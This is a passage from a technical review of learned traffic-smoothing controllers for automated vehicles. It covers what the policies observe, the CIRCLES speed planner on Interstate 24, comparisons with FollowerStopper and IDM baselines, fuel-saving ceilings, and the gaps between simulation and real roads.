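The researchers compared the learned policy with FollowerStopper, the hand-written rule from the Arizona ring, with its target speed set to the downstream limit. The learned policy did better under the training conditions. When the researchers changed the limit, they reset FollowerStopper to match but did not give the learned policy the new limit, and the two performed about equally well.

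A likely explanation is that the limit affects the local measurements. Once the congestion has spread upstream, the cars ahead of the AV average roughly the speed of the slow zone and keep gaps typical of that speed. Similarly, the ring road's density is hidden but affects every gap. But the slow zone caused all the congestion in the Interstate 210 test, so the policy did not face the harder problem of telling a passing wave from a new queue.

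### What past speeds add

A policy can infer some of what it can't observe now from what it observed earlier. If the car ahead has slowed down and sped up again several times in the last few minutes, the next slowdown is probably another stop-and-go wave.

The simplest way to add memory is to give the network recent measurements along with the current ones. The CIRCLES controller that outputs accelerations received the last half second of speeds. (Jang and colleagues describe these as the AV's own speeds in one place and as its leader's in two others.) The network CIRCLES used on the road in slow traffic received the AV's own speeds over the last second. Such a short history can show whether a car is braking and how it responds to commands. But the fastest-growing wave in the earlier worked example has a period of about 40 seconds, so one second of it looks like a steady rise or fall. Covering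 a whole wave would take 400 past values at ten per second, or a summary such as the 38-second average that the car in the third Arizona run used to set its target speed.

A recurrent network learns its own summary of past observations. In the Flow ring experiment, it performed only slightly better than the network without memory. The policy couldn't observe the traffic density directly, but density stays constant during a run and can largely be inferred from the current gap. The experiment therefore can't show how much memory would help on a highway, where conditions ahead keep changing.

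At the simulated bottleneck, Vinitsky and colleagues gave each AV a single hand-picked memory, a counter of how long its speed had been below 0.2 metres per second, so that an AV at the entrance could track how long it had waited. They suspect that the lack of any other memory limited their results and suggest trying recurrent networks next.

A policy with memory needs a larger network, and it also learns to interpret past speeds from how simulated drivers behave before a wave or a queue. If real drivers behave differently, its inferences may be wrong.

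### Training with information the car will not have

A simulator holds the position and speed of every vehicle, and training can use this information even if the finished policy can't, as CIRCLES did with its value function. Vinitsky and colleagues trained each AV without the observations and commands of the others, and at a penetration rate of 40 percent many of their training runs became unstable. They think this was probably because the other AVs kept changing their behaviour.

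Another approach is to train a policy with limited sensing to copy a controller with wide sensing. *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen, 2022) points out that wave-smoothing controllers often need to be told the right steady speed or need measurements from far down the road, which makes them hard to use on an arbitrary highway. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Fu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller of this kind, in which an upper layer chooses a desired speed from the state of the traffic downstream and a lower layer keeps a safe and reasonable gap.

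The CIRCLES team compared such an expert with a learned copy that observed only the AV and the car ahead. It chose a controller as the expert because copying people would reproduce the driving that causes the waves. The training went as follows:

1. Run the expert in simulation with wide sensing, and record its command in every situation.
2. Train a network to predict those commands from the local measurements alone.
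3. Let the network drive, record the situations it gets into, and add the commands the expert would have given there.
4. Retrain on the larger set and repeat.

The third step, from an algorithm called DAgger, is needed because small errors add up. A network that follows slightly too closely soon reaches gaps the expert never had, and without this step it would have no examples of what to do there.

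Across ten scenarios with different levels of congestion, the expert cut energy use by an average of 16.57 percent and the copy by 14.50 percent, about seven eighths as much. The copy left larger gaps and slowed down more smoothly than the expert in moderate waves, but the expert did slightly better in sharp, frequent waves.

The difference of two percentage points measures how much this expert gained from wide sensing, and a better expert might gain more. Copying also can't solve the problem of the wave and the queue. Suppose the expert holds its speed for the wave and brakes at 0.13 metres per second squared for the queue, and both are equally common. A copy trained to minimise its squared error would brake at about 0.07 in both cases, which is too hard for the wave and too gentle for the queue.

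### What extra sensing is worth at a bottleneck

Vinitsky and colleagues directly tested how much a policy gains from more information. The table shows how many vehicles per hour got through their bottleneck when 3,500 per hour arrived. With only simulated human drivers, about 1,550 got through.

| AVs | Car ahead + number of cars in the bottleneck | Same + average speeds on three road sections | Nearest cars in every lane + number in the bottleneck + average speeds |
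|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,863 | 1,888 |
| 20% | 1,811 | 1,897 | 1,980 |
| 40% | 1,878 | 1,910 | 2,034 |

When 5 percent of vehicles are AVs, the three observation sets give nearly the same result. The richest set is clearly better only at 20 and 40 percent, probably because a few AVs can't do much with detailed observations. The smaller differences are uncertain, since the standard deviation of outflow was 29 to 114 vehicles per hour and each figure comes from the best of 35 training runs.

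All three sets include non-local information. Even the "minimal" set includes the number of cars in the bottleneck, which takes cameras or sensors in the road to measure, and the waiting time that a hand-written rule would choose. In the only test of local sensing, 10 percent of vehicles were AVs, which observed the nearest cars ahead and behind in every lane. Outflow was about 100 vehicles per hour lower than with the richest set, but still well above that of human driving, preserving roughly 70 percent of the gain.

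The researchers could not establish how these AVs managed without the count. The policy may not need it, or may infer congestion from the speed of the cars in view. They also suggest the AVs may have learned to signal to one another through their speeds and gaps.

Unlike a real radar, the simulated one could detect a car at any distance, and other vehicles never blocked its view. Policies that also received the bottleneck data lost little performance when the researchers cut the range to 140 or even 20 metres, which suggests that they relied mainly on that data.

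The AVs also received a signal marking each nearby vehicle as automated or human-driven, a distinction radar can't detect. The intersection policy of Yan and Wu needs the same information. Its observations, which they describe as local, include the positions of groups led by AVs. In practice, both designs would need messages between cars or a roadside system that tracks the AVs.

### Messages between cars

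Messages can warn an AV before the car ahead reacts. In *CAV-AHDV-CAV* (Chen, Tiu and colleagues, 2024), an AV receives the speed and position of the next AV ahead. The policy treats all the human drivers between the two as one long vehicle, so it doesn't have to predict each of them. It tries to keep the right gap and speed relative to the car directly ahead and the distant AV.

The same paper calculates how long a slowdown takes to travel down a line of human drivers by dividing the length of the line by the sum of the traffic speed and the wave speed, which is 4.4 metres per second in the paper. Suppose traffic moves at 10 metres per second with one car every 19.4 metres, the CIRCLES equilibrium gap plus a 5-metre car. At a penetration rate of 10 percent, there are on average nine human drivers between AVs, and a message from one AV reaches the next about 12 seconds before the slowdown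 reaches the car in front of it. At 5 percent, the message arrives about 26 seconds before. In the example of the wave and the queue, that could be enough time to learn which one lies ahead.

Chen and colleagues report fewer collisions and steadier time gaps than with the other controllers they tested, but their test was easier than a highway. They used 10-second recordings of pairs of cars, in which the first car stood in for the distant AV and the second for the whole group of human drivers. A group of one car causes little delay, and ten seconds is too short to show a full wave. They also assumed that messages arrive in real time and that nobody changes lanes. Every AV would need a compatible radio, and where AVs are rare, the next one may be out of range.

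### The CIRCLES speed planner

A central server, the Speed Planner, collected traffic data and sent each CIRCLES car a target speed over the mobile network. The cars did not exchange messages. The server's main source was INRIX, a company that sells live traffic data. INRIX reports one average speed per road segment and updates it every minute. According to Jang and colleagues, the segments are typically 500 to 800 metres long, and the speeds are about three minutes old and combine all lanes.

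Each of these limits can hide a wave. Waves move upstream at 10 to 20 kilometres per hour, so in three minutes they travel 500 metres to a kilometre. A wave that INRIX places 2 kilometres ahead of a car may be only 1 kilometre ahead. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites measured delays of three to five minutes, and in some cases up to ten. Averaging hides waves too. If half the cars in a segment crawl at 2 metres per second and the other half drive at 14, the average is 8, the same as for steady traffic at that speed. An average over four lanes also can't show which lane is blocked.

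Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, describe how the server tried to correct for this before it sent out new targets:

1. **Prediction.** A neural network received the last six minutes of INRIX data and the time of day, and predicted which segments would be at the front of a slowdown three minutes later. The team had trained it on morning traffic from January 2020 to October 2022. The server then shifted the latest INRIX speeds to the predicted positions.
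2. **Fusion.** Each CIRCLES car reported its speed, position and lane about once a second. The server averaged these reports for each car and overwrote the INRIX estimate for that lane and short stretch of road.
3. **Smoothing.** The target speed at any point was the average of the estimated speeds over a fixed distance ahead.
4. **Buffer.** If the front of a slowdown stayed in one place, the server treated it as a standing bottleneck and lowered the targets upstream of it.

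Smoothing makes the cars slow down early. Suppose the fixed distance is 1,000 metres and traffic moves at 20 metres per second for the next 750 metres, then at 8. The target speed is (750 × 20 + 250 × 8)/1,000, or 17 metres per second. Half a kilometre further on, it is 11. The car reaches the slow traffic at close to that traffic's speed, with a gap ahead of it.

The buffer step separates two cases that a car can't tell apart with its own sensors. If a slowdown moves upstream at a steady pace, the server treats it as a wave and uses the smoothed speeds as targets. If it stays in place, a learned policy separate from the one in the cars chooses a target density for traffic upstream of the bottleneck. Its reward is the bottleneck's throughput. A lower density requires a longer buffer to hold the same number of cars.

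These corrections are incomplete. The prediction always looks three minutes ahead, so if the data are five minutes old, the estimate is still two minutes out of date, and a wave may be 300 to 700 metres from where the server places it. The cars' reports help only in lanes and stretches where a CIRCLES car has just been. They may also distort the estimate, because a CIRCLES car slowed by its own target reports a low speed. The server may then lower the targets of the cars behind it, even though the surrounding traffic is moving faster.

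In simulation, Wang and colleagues report that the system raised bottleneck throughput by 5 percent and cut the standard deviation of speeds by 34 percent. These figures combine the effects of the planner and the cars, so they don't show what the downstream data added. Jang and colleagues come closer to isolating that contribution by running the same car controllers with two versions of the planner. In a simulated stop-and-go wave with 4 percent AVs, fuel economy was 37.9 miles per gallon without control. With the network for slow traffic, it was 46.5 with one planner and 49.4 with the other, so changing only the target speeds made a 6 percent difference.

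### What the deployed policy observed

Two networks ran on the road, one for speeds below 60 miles per hour and one for speeds above. Neither received the distance to the car ahead or that car's speed.

| Input | Acceleration controller | Deployed, below 60 mph | Deployed, above 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV's own speed | yes | yes | yes |
| speed of the car ahead, and space gap | yes | no | no |
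| whether a car is within about 80 m ahead | no | yes | yes |
| planner's target speed at the car's position | yes | yes | yes |
| target speeds 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead | yes | yes | no |
| planner's largest recommended gap | no | yes | yes |
| gaps at which hand-written rules take over | yes | no | no |
| current ACC speed and gap settings | no | yes | yes |
| recent past | speeds over 0.5 s | 10 speeds, 10 requested speeds, 5 accelerations | 6 accelerations |

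A policy that needed the gap to the car ahead would have run on only a few of the nearly 100 cars, because the team had limited access to them. Lee and colleagues list three models in the fleet, the Nissan Rogue, the Cadillac XT5 and the Toyota RAV4. All have forward radar for their adaptive cruise control (ACC), but the team could not read its data on every model, partly because of the carmakers' trade secrets. On the Nissan and the Cadillac, the team could change only the ACC's settings.

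The ACC still measured the gap and kept the car at a safe distance, so the missing information affected only the policy's planning. A car 25 metres ahead and one 75 metres ahead give the policy the same input. At 10 metres per second, the longest ACC setting keeps a gap of about 20 metres, so the AV has 5 metres to spare in the first case and 55 in the second. This spare distance determines how large a slowdown the AV can absorb, but the policy has no direct measure of it.

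The policy can infer some of the missing information. If the AV drives well below its speed setting for several seconds, the ACC is probably following a slower car. The AV's recent accelerations show whether that car is speeding up or slowing down, though only after the ACC has reacted. The policy depends on the planner for everything further ahead.

In simulation, the deployed version raised fuel economy as much as the last version that observed the gap. This doesn't show that the gap was unimportant, because the team also changed the commands, the reward and several inputs, and those changes may have made up for a loss from removing the gap.

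## What does it mean to beat human driving?

A learned policy reported to beat human driving has usually beaten a formula that simulates human driving. In most simulation studies, the baseline is a run in which every car follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with constants the researchers chose. Other studies compare the policy with recorded drivers, the car's own adaptive cruise control, a controller engineers wrote by hand, or the best result a computer can calculate for that traffic.

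| Baseline | What a win over it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| simulated drivers, no AVs | the policy improves traffic made up of those simulated drivers | whether real drivers make waves of the same strength |
| recorded human driving | the AV drives more smoothly than a person did behind the same car | how the drivers behind would have responded, since a recording can't react |
| stock ACC | learning adds something to a system that many cars already have | whether the traffic is better off than with no automation |
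| hand-written controller | training found a better rule than the engineers' rule with those settings | whether better settings would close the gap |
| computed optimum | a win is impossible if the calculation is exact, so only the shortfall is informative | whether the traffic model is right |

### How the simulated drivers limit the gain

A smoothing policy can recover only the speed and fuel lost to stop-and-go waves. In a simulation, researchers determine the size of that loss when they choose the parameters of the simulated drivers.

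In *EnduRL*, Poudel, Li and Heaslip (2023) simulated 22 cars on a ring road at a density of 81 per kilometre, which makes the ring about 272 metres long. With only IDM drivers, the cars averaged 3.58 metres per second. One controlled car raised this to 5.20 with FollowerStopper, 5.33 with the self-averaging controller from the Arizona ring, and 5.25 with a learned policy of the kind used in Flow's ring experiment. All three gains lie between 45 and 49 percent because each controlled car removed the waves and was then limited by the uniform-flow speed, which is about 5.3 at this density.

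The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how badly the simulated drivers do alone. These drivers accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. If that limit were 2, the uniform-flow speed would stay the same, because maximum acceleration does not affect the equilibrium gap, but the traffic would become string-stable. With a maximum of 1, the left side of the string-stability test is 0.199 and f_s is 0.272, so small waves grow. With 2, the values are 0.607 and 0.544, so small waves fade. The simulated drivers would then reach about 5.3 metres per second without help, and the same AV with the same policy would gain almost nothing.

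Jang and colleagues deliberately chose constants that make waves likely to form, which is sensible for training because a policy can't learn to damp waves that never form. But the resulting percentage is a poor forecast unless the simulated waves are about as strong and as frequent as real ones. The ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real freeway, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026).

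Simulated drivers who are too stable mislead in the other direction. He and colleagues point out that some traffic models are too stable to break down as real traffic does. In such a model, a car that slows down to absorb one wave can't start another behind it, so the results miss this harm. They also describe an early speed-limit controller that predicted traffic with the same model that simulated it, which amounts to assuming perfect prediction. A policy trained and tested among identical IDM drivers has much the same advantage.

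### Recorded drivers and factory cruise control

Recordings of human driving avoid the choice of constants, but the recorded cars don't react to the AV. If it slows down early, the cars behind it still move as they did in the recording. The comparison can therefore show how much fuel the AV itself would have saved, but not how it would have affected the traffic. In the CIRCLES simulator, only the lead car replayed a real drive, so the baseline for the cars behind it was still the IDM.

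Stock ACC is a more demanding comparison than it sounds, and it is often missing. A simple textbook formula for how such a system keeps its gap is

acceleration = k₁·(s − h·v) + k₂·(speed of the car ahead − v)

where s is the space gap, v the car's own speed, h the time gap setting, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that determine how strongly the car reacts. For this law the string-stability test reduces to

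k₁·h²/2 + k₂·h ≥ 1

Poudel and colleagues used k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.4. At the three gap settings of the CIRCLES cars, these values make the left side 0.70 at 1.2 seconds, 0.94 at 1.5 seconds and 1.40 at 2.0 seconds. A car with these values would amplify small waves at the two shorter settings and damp them at the longest. Any delay in the car's response makes amplification more likely.

Measurements of commercial systems are also mixed. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which ACC cars reduced throughput, made traffic less stable and burned more fuel. Some field experiments found that ACC damped disturbances at longer gap settings, while others found that speed swings grew as they passed down a line of ACC cars.

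The type of engine matters too. Geffen and colleagues compared electric and combustion cars under ACC in recordings from European test tracks and quiet public roads. The electric cars drove more smoothly, had over 85 percent fewer critical safety events, and lowered the emissions of the whole line of cars by up to 26.2 percent. The sample had 269 electric followers but only 57 combustion ones, so the evidence on combustion cars is limited. Still, a policy that beats the stock ACC of 2020 may not beat the stock ACC of a mostly electric fleet.

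A stock adaptive cruise control (ACC) baseline matters most for policies that act through the ACC, as the deployed CIRCLES controller did. A comparison with human drivers measures the combined effect of the network and the ACC. Separating the two requires testing the same cars on stock ACC, which is relevant to interpreting the results from Tennessee.

### FollowerStopper, the usual hand-written controller

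FollowerStopper, which Stern and colleagues ran on the Arizona ring, is the hand-written controller that researchers most often compare with learned ones. It drives at a target speed U whenever the gap to the car ahead is long enough. As the gap shortens, it moves towards that car's speed, and at very short gaps it commands a stop.

Three boundaries divide long gaps from short ones. With the published settings, in metres, they are

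s₁ = 4.5 + c²/3

s₂ = 5.25 + c²/2

s₃ = 6 + c²

Here c is the closing speed in metres per second, or zero if the gap is not shrinking. A car that closes in at speed c and sheds that speed at a steady rate d needs c²/(2d) metres to do it. The three boundaries use rates of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second squared, each with a fixed margin on top. With w for the speed of the car ahead, or U if that is lower, the commanded speed is:

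| Gap s | Commanded speed |
|---|---|
| up to s₁ | 0 |
| between s₁ and s₂ | w·(s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁) |
| between s₂ and s₃ | w + (U − w)·(s − s₂)/(s₃ − s₂) |
| above s₃ | U |

For example, an AV might be driving at its target of 7.5 metres per second behind a car doing 5.5. The closing speed is 2 metres per second, so the boundaries are 5.8, 7.25 and 10 metres. At a gap of 12 metres, the AV stays at 7.5. At 9 metres the commanded speed is 6.8. At 6.5 metres it is 2.6, which is slower than the car ahead, so the gap widens again.

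The FollowerStopper law does not set U. Bhadani (2025), in *Followerstopper Revisited*, describes U as the speed at which the traffic should flow stably, and notes that an expert or a second controller has to supply it. The Arizona team found that 7.5 metres per second worked on their ring but 8.0 did not. The result of any comparison between a learned policy and FollowerStopper therefore depends partly on the choice of U.

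Choosing a target speed is easy on a ring road, because one speed applies to the whole road and a single AV can make the other vehicles settle at it. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) notes that on a straight single-lane road, an AV that travels more slowly than its leader falls behind. The right target speed there changes with the traffic downstream, and someone has to supply it.

### Learned and hand-written controllers side by side

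*The Lord of the Ring Road* (Chou, Bagabaldo and Bayen, 2022) is the largest comparison of controllers on the ring. It tests ten published AV controllers in Flow, in more than 3,000 simulations. The share of AVs ranges from one car to all of them, with the AVs either in a row or spread out among the human drivers, and each set-up is run ten times. The learned controller gave the most consistent improvement across all shares and arrangements, measured by the time to calm the traffic, the largest gap, the distance driven and fuel economy.

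One year later, Poudel and colleagues got a very different result for a learned policy. They had made the traffic rougher by adding accelerations recorded on Interstate 24 to the simulated drivers. The table gives the flow on a ring with 85 cars per kilometre, which was 986 vehicles per hour with no AVs.

| AVs | FollowerStopper | Self-averaging controller | Earlier learned policy | Poudel and colleagues' policy |
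|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,214 | 1,260 | 1,060 | 1,272 |
| 20% | 1,318 | 1,296 | 654 | 1,378 |
| 40% | 1,346 | 1,284 | 338 | 1,448 |
| 60% | 1,128 | 1,324 | 280 | 1,524 |

The earlier learned policy helped slightly when it controlled a single car. With 20 percent AVs, its throughput was a third lower than that of the simulated humans, and with 60 percent it was less than a third of theirs. Above 5 percent, the AVs drove in a row. The policy had learned to leave room as the only AV, so each copy in the row may have left that same room, though the study did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the claim that "reinforcement learning is the most consistent" holds for one network in one set of tests.

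Neither hand-written controller was better on every measure. With one AV, FollowerStopper had a worst-case time to collision of 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the self-averaging controller, and got more miles per gallon. The self-averaging controller had higher throughput and damped 61 percent of a test disturbance, compared with 54 percent for FollowerStopper.

As a single AV on the ring, the new policy appears to win on every measure, but no single car achieved all of these results. The safety and stability figures come from a network rewarded for those goals, and the fuel and throughput figures come from another rewarded for efficiency. At the simulated bottleneck with 5 percent AVs, the efficiency network raised throughput by 26 percent, from 1,652 to 2,086 vehicles per hour, but fuel economy fell by 31 percent, from 15.8 to 10.9 miles per gallon.

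The result also depends on whose speed is measured. On the double ring studied by Yan and colleagues, the AV could travel faster under a short hand-written rule, or under a policy rewarded for its own speed, than under a policy rewarded for everyone's speed. The rule needs only a target speed. It accelerates at three quarters of the maximum rate when the car is below the target and brakes at three quarters of the maximum rate when it is above.

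On open roads, the evidence for learning is somewhat better. In the Interstate 210 simulation, the learned policy performed about as well as FollowerStopper without knowing the downstream speed limit, which FollowerStopper used as its target speed, U. This is an advantage because a suitable target isn't readily available on a highway. But although the speed limit was a natural choice for U, another value might have saved more fuel.

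*Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) notes that an AV on a small ring also influences the cars in front of it, while on a real road its influence travels only backwards. A policy can therefore beat a hand-written rule on a ring by influencing the cars ahead, which it could not do on a highway, so results from a ring need particular care.

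### The CIRCLES simulation results

Before the road test, the CIRCLES team compared its candidate controllers in simulation with 4 percent AVs. The baseline was IDM drivers throughout. The three scenarios were a stop-and-go wave ("shockwave"), a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic. The team ran each controller with two versions of the Speed Planner, A and B. The table gives the percent of fuel saved per mile and the percent change in average speed, with planner A first and B second. Microaccel F is one of the hand-written controllers.

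| Controller | Shockwave: fuel | Shockwave: speed | Bottleneck: fuel | Bottleneck: speed | Free flow: fuel | Free flow: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaccel F | 14.9 / 12.2 | +0.5 / +0.4 | 1.1 / 1.3 | +3.2 / +3.4 | 15.8 / 15.7 | −15.2 / −15.4 |
| learned, low-speed | 18.5 / 23.2 | −1.7 / −2.2 | 6.7 / 8.2 | +8.7 / +8.1 | 25.1 / 29.5 | −27.5 / −34.3 |
| learned, high-speed | −1.4 / −2.8 | +0.1 / +0.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | +3.2 / +3.2 | 0.0 / −0.2 | +0.3 / +0.4 |
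| deployed combination | 17.5 / 23.0 | −2.1 / −2.3 | 2.9 / 2.9 | +9.2 / +9.2 | 0.0 / −0.2 | +0.3 / +0.4 |

Jang and colleagues list fuel economy in miles per gallon, but the percentage beside it is the fuel saved per mile, not the increase in miles per gallon. In the shockwave, the low-speed policy with planner A raised fuel economy from 37.92 to 46.51 miles per gallon. That is 22.7 percent more miles per gallon, but only 18.5 percent less fuel over the same distance (1 − 37.92/46.51). With planner B the two figures are 30.2 and 23.2 percent. The percentages for speed and throughput are ordinary increases. The team probably confused the two measures in its summary of its five versions, which lists the deployed one as getting 23 percent more miles per gallon. In the simulation results, 23 percent matches the fuel saved with planner B.

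The low-speed policy saves a lot of fuel in free flow because it drives much more slowly, which is why a second policy takes over above 60 miles per hour. Over ten miles, planner A's version adds just over three minutes to each driver's trip and saves about a quarter of a litre of fuel. Any driver could save the same amount by slowing down. Microaccel F has the same problem to a lesser degree, and the deployed combination saves nothing in free flow.

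At the bottleneck, the low-speed policy alone saved 6.7 to 8.2 percent of the fuel, while the combined version that went on the road saved 2.9 percent. Jang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The cars averaged about 12 miles per hour there, so the switch at 60 miles per hour should rarely have mattered. When they discuss the bottleneck, they quote the low-speed policy's figures.

Learned control did beat hand-written control, but its advantage was limited. In the shockwave with planner A, Microaccel F beat four of the five learned candidates, whose savings ranged from −1.4 to 13.3 percent, and lost only to the low-speed policy, by 3.5 points. With planner B, the low-speed policy beat Microaccel F by 11 points, and two other learned candidates beat it by 2.1 and 0.2 points. The comparison also included fewer distinct hand-written controllers than it appears to, because four of the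 six Microaccel variants have identical results in every column.

These results come from just two recorded drives, and the team also used them to choose which controller to deploy. Choosing the best of several candidates by their test scores and then reporting the winner's score tends to overstate how well it performs. On another congested recording from Interstate 24, the learned controller with 4 percent AVs raised fuel economy by 9.1 percent, less than half the gain in the shockwave.

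### How much could perfect smoothing save?

These percentages can be compared with a calculated optimum. In optimal control, a computer receives the lead car's complete speed recording and the exact formula for how the drivers behind it behave, then searches for the accelerations that burn the least fuel. No policy on a road can match this, because the optimizer receives data on every slowdown before it happens.

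Lee and colleagues describe optimal control as one of the methods CIRCLES worked on. The project's benchmark saved up to 10 percent with one AV and 24 percent with eight. Eight AVs saved only 2.4 times as much as one because each AV leaves a smaller wave for the next. The 18 to 23 percent saved in the shockwave is consistent with the 10 percent here because the two results come from different recordings and different lines of cars. For the same reason, such a benchmark is a ceiling only for policies tested on the same drives.

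Ji and colleagues estimated a ceiling for real traffic. They traced more than 500,000 virtual cars through speeds measured by the Interstate 24 cameras on weekday mornings over nine weeks, from May to July 2024. For each car, they calculated a smoother drive with the same start, end and travel time. This drive kept the speed as close to constant as possible without passing the original car or falling more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind it.

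For passenger cars, carbon dioxide emissions fell by an average of 9.8 to 14.1 percent, depending on the lane. In the emission model they used, that equals the fuel saved. Three of their results bear on simulation studies:

- A small gap brings much of the benefit. With only 0.02 miles (32 metres) allowed, the saving was already 6 to 11 percent, depending on the lane.
- The daily average ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 percent. The lowest came on a day with several closed lanes and very severe waves, because no reasonable gap can absorb a long, deep slowdown.
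- Heavy trucks could save 26 to 32 percent, two to three times as much as cars.

These figures assume that every car drives the smoothed profile with full knowledge of the future. A few AVs without that knowledge should save less on average, so a claim of 20 percent for ordinary mornings on this highway would need an explanation, such as slower travel. Savings on a single drive can be larger, and the best reached about 25 percent.

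The estimate is still not a strict maximum. The calculation minimized changes in speed, and minimizing fuel use directly might save a little more. The virtual cars also follow speeds averaged over 4 seconds and about 32 metres, which probably hides some of individual drivers' braking. Earlier studies had reported savings of 2 to 40 percent. None of the studies that Ji and colleagues compare limited the gap.

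### When the test changes, the ranking changes

In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested how much a ranking of methods depends on the chosen road. They studied traffic signals, where the learner controls the lights and not the cars. They took four learned methods that had looked good on a few intersections and trained and tested each one separately on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type is. They compared these methods with a tuned fixed timing and with "max pressure", an older rule-based method.

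Both older methods beat all four learned ones. Scores are average delays relative to a simple, untuned fixed timing. IPPO, a learned method, had scored 0.84 (16 percent less delay) on a single intersection in Ingolstadt, but over the whole set it scored 1.7 (70 percent more delay) and came last.

Here each intersection got its own newly trained network, and none was tested on a road outside its training, unlike in the failed transfer between Salt Lake City and Atlanta in the eco-driving tests. The training method itself was unreliable from one intersection to the next. Jayawardana and colleagues found the same pattern in standard control problems outside traffic. PPO and TRPO did equally well on one obstacle course for a simulated quadcopter, but PPO was ahead by about three quarters of the full scale on another. They suspect that designers also tune rewards to one version of a task, and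 that those rewards suit the other versions poorly.

Researchers who study wave smoothing have the same habit. He and colleagues list 18 strategies for suppressing waves with speed limits or single cars, along with how their designers tested them. Fourteen were tested on only one wave, although real freeways often have several at once.

Chance also affects the results in two ways. The same trained network performs differently from one simulation run to the next because the simulated drivers behave randomly, and training again from a new random start produces a different network. Averaging five or ten simulation runs, as the ring studies did, reduces only the first kind of variation. The bottleneck results that Vinitsky and colleagues took from the best of 35 training runs show what the method can achieve, but a team that trains once should not expect to match them.

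Variation between runs alone can hide a moderate gain. Suppose throughput varies between runs with a standard deviation of 200 vehicles per hour, about what Flow's bottleneck benchmark showed. With five runs each, the difference between two controllers' average throughput has a standard error of about 126, so a gain of 100 could easily be luck. With 40 runs each, the standard error falls to about 45, and the same gain is harder to attribute to chance.

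### Questions to ask about a claimed gain

- Which drivers stand for the humans, and would they make waves without any disturbance? If so, how do those waves compare with measured ones?
- Is the percentage miles per gallon or fuel? A rise of 30 percent in the first is a fall of 23 percent in the second.
- Did the trip take longer? Fuel saved by driving more slowly on an open road needs no AV.
- Does the figure cover all the cars, including those behind the AV and those waiting to enter, or only the AV?
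- Who chose the hand-written controller's target speed, and did they tune it for this road and this density?
- Would the same car on stock ACC have done as well?
- Do the safety, fuel and throughput figures all belong to the same network, and is it the one that the team deployed?
- Did the researchers pick the policy on the same drives that they report?
- How many roads, recordings and training runs lie behind the average, and is the gain larger than the spread between them?
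- How does it compare with the calculated best for the same traffic? A policy that gets 8 percent where 10 is possible has done better than one that gets 15 where 40 is.

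## How far does a simulated result carry over to real drivers?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on real roads. It can come from the AV, which may respond to commands more slowly than its simulated version, or from the people around it, who may not drive like the simulated ones. Researchers have had some success narrowing the gap on the AV's side, but they know much less about the human side. The human side matters more for smoothing traffic because most of the promised benefit goes to the drivers behind the AV.

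### What a policy can exploit and what it never learns

Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward in the simulator, whether or not it would work on a road. The AV that smoothed a neighbouring lane with its turn signal, for example, relied on simulated drivers who kept braking for it. *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar loophole at a simulated roundabout. The simulator counted no speed for cars that had not yet entered the road, so the policy blocked one entrance and let traffic from the other go very fast. The researchers had to add penalties for cars that stood still or crawled.

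Other simplifications offer no loophole, but they keep the policy from learning something it will need.

| | In a typical simulator | On a road |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | follow one formula with fixed constants | differ from one another, get tired or impatient, and may crowd a car that leaves a long gap |
| Collisions | a rule prevents nearly all of them | a driver who looks away can hit an AV that brakes |
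| Lane changes | absent, or governed by simple rules | depend on gaps, exits, habits and carpool lanes |
| Commands | take effect at once | engine, brakes and ACC respond late |
| Sensors | give exact speeds and distances | give noisy values, and some not at all |

In the roundabout simulation, a rule kept each car from going so fast that it would hit the car ahead if that car braked as hard as it could. When the AV brakes hard in front of these cars, they slow down, which lowers the AV's reward somewhat but almost never causes a crash.

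A car that responds late loses some of the gap that a smoothing policy depends on. For the CIRCLES controller that outputs accelerations, Jang and colleagues assumed that the car reaches the commanded acceleration instantly. If a real car closing on the vehicle ahead at 4 metres per second takes half a second to respond, the gap shrinks by 2 metres in that time, a loss that the assumption leaves out.

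Sensor error was also a problem for the deployed CIRCLES policy, which needed the car's recent accelerations. The team calculated these from speed readings 0.1 seconds apart instead of reading them directly from the car's internal network. At that spacing, an error of 0.1 metres per second in one reading produces an acceleration error of 1 metre per second squared, so the team averaged the last four estimates. This cuts the error to 0.25 metres per second squared but makes the value slightly out of date.

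### The CIRCLES one-lane simulator

CIRCLES trained its policies behind recordings of real drives instead of simulating the whole highway. The procedure had five steps:

1. **Record.** People drove an instrumented car along 14.5 kilometres of Interstate 24, on different days and in traffic that ranged from free-flowing to stationary. The car logged its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the space gap and its GPS position.
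2. **Clean.** The team put the car's data and the GPS data on one clock.
3. **Replay.** The leader repeats one recorded speed profile exactly, with the AV and 24 IDM drivers behind it.
4. **Train.** Ten times a second, the policy gives a command and the simulator moves the 25 cars behind the leader. The simulator then calculates the fuel they burned, and from this the reward.
5. **Evaluate.** The team ran the finished policy on recordings that it had kept out of training, with up to 200 cars in line.

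In one evaluation, ten AVs drove behind the recorded leader, each followed by 19 simulated drivers. After about five minutes, the leader stopped. None of the AVs that Jang and colleagues plotted had to stop, and speeds varied less behind each successive AV. Fuel economy across all 200 cars was 12.67 percent better than when IDM drivers took the AVs' places. This is good evidence, of a kind a ring road can't provide, that the policy can absorb slowdowns as long and deep as those real drivers meet on this highway.

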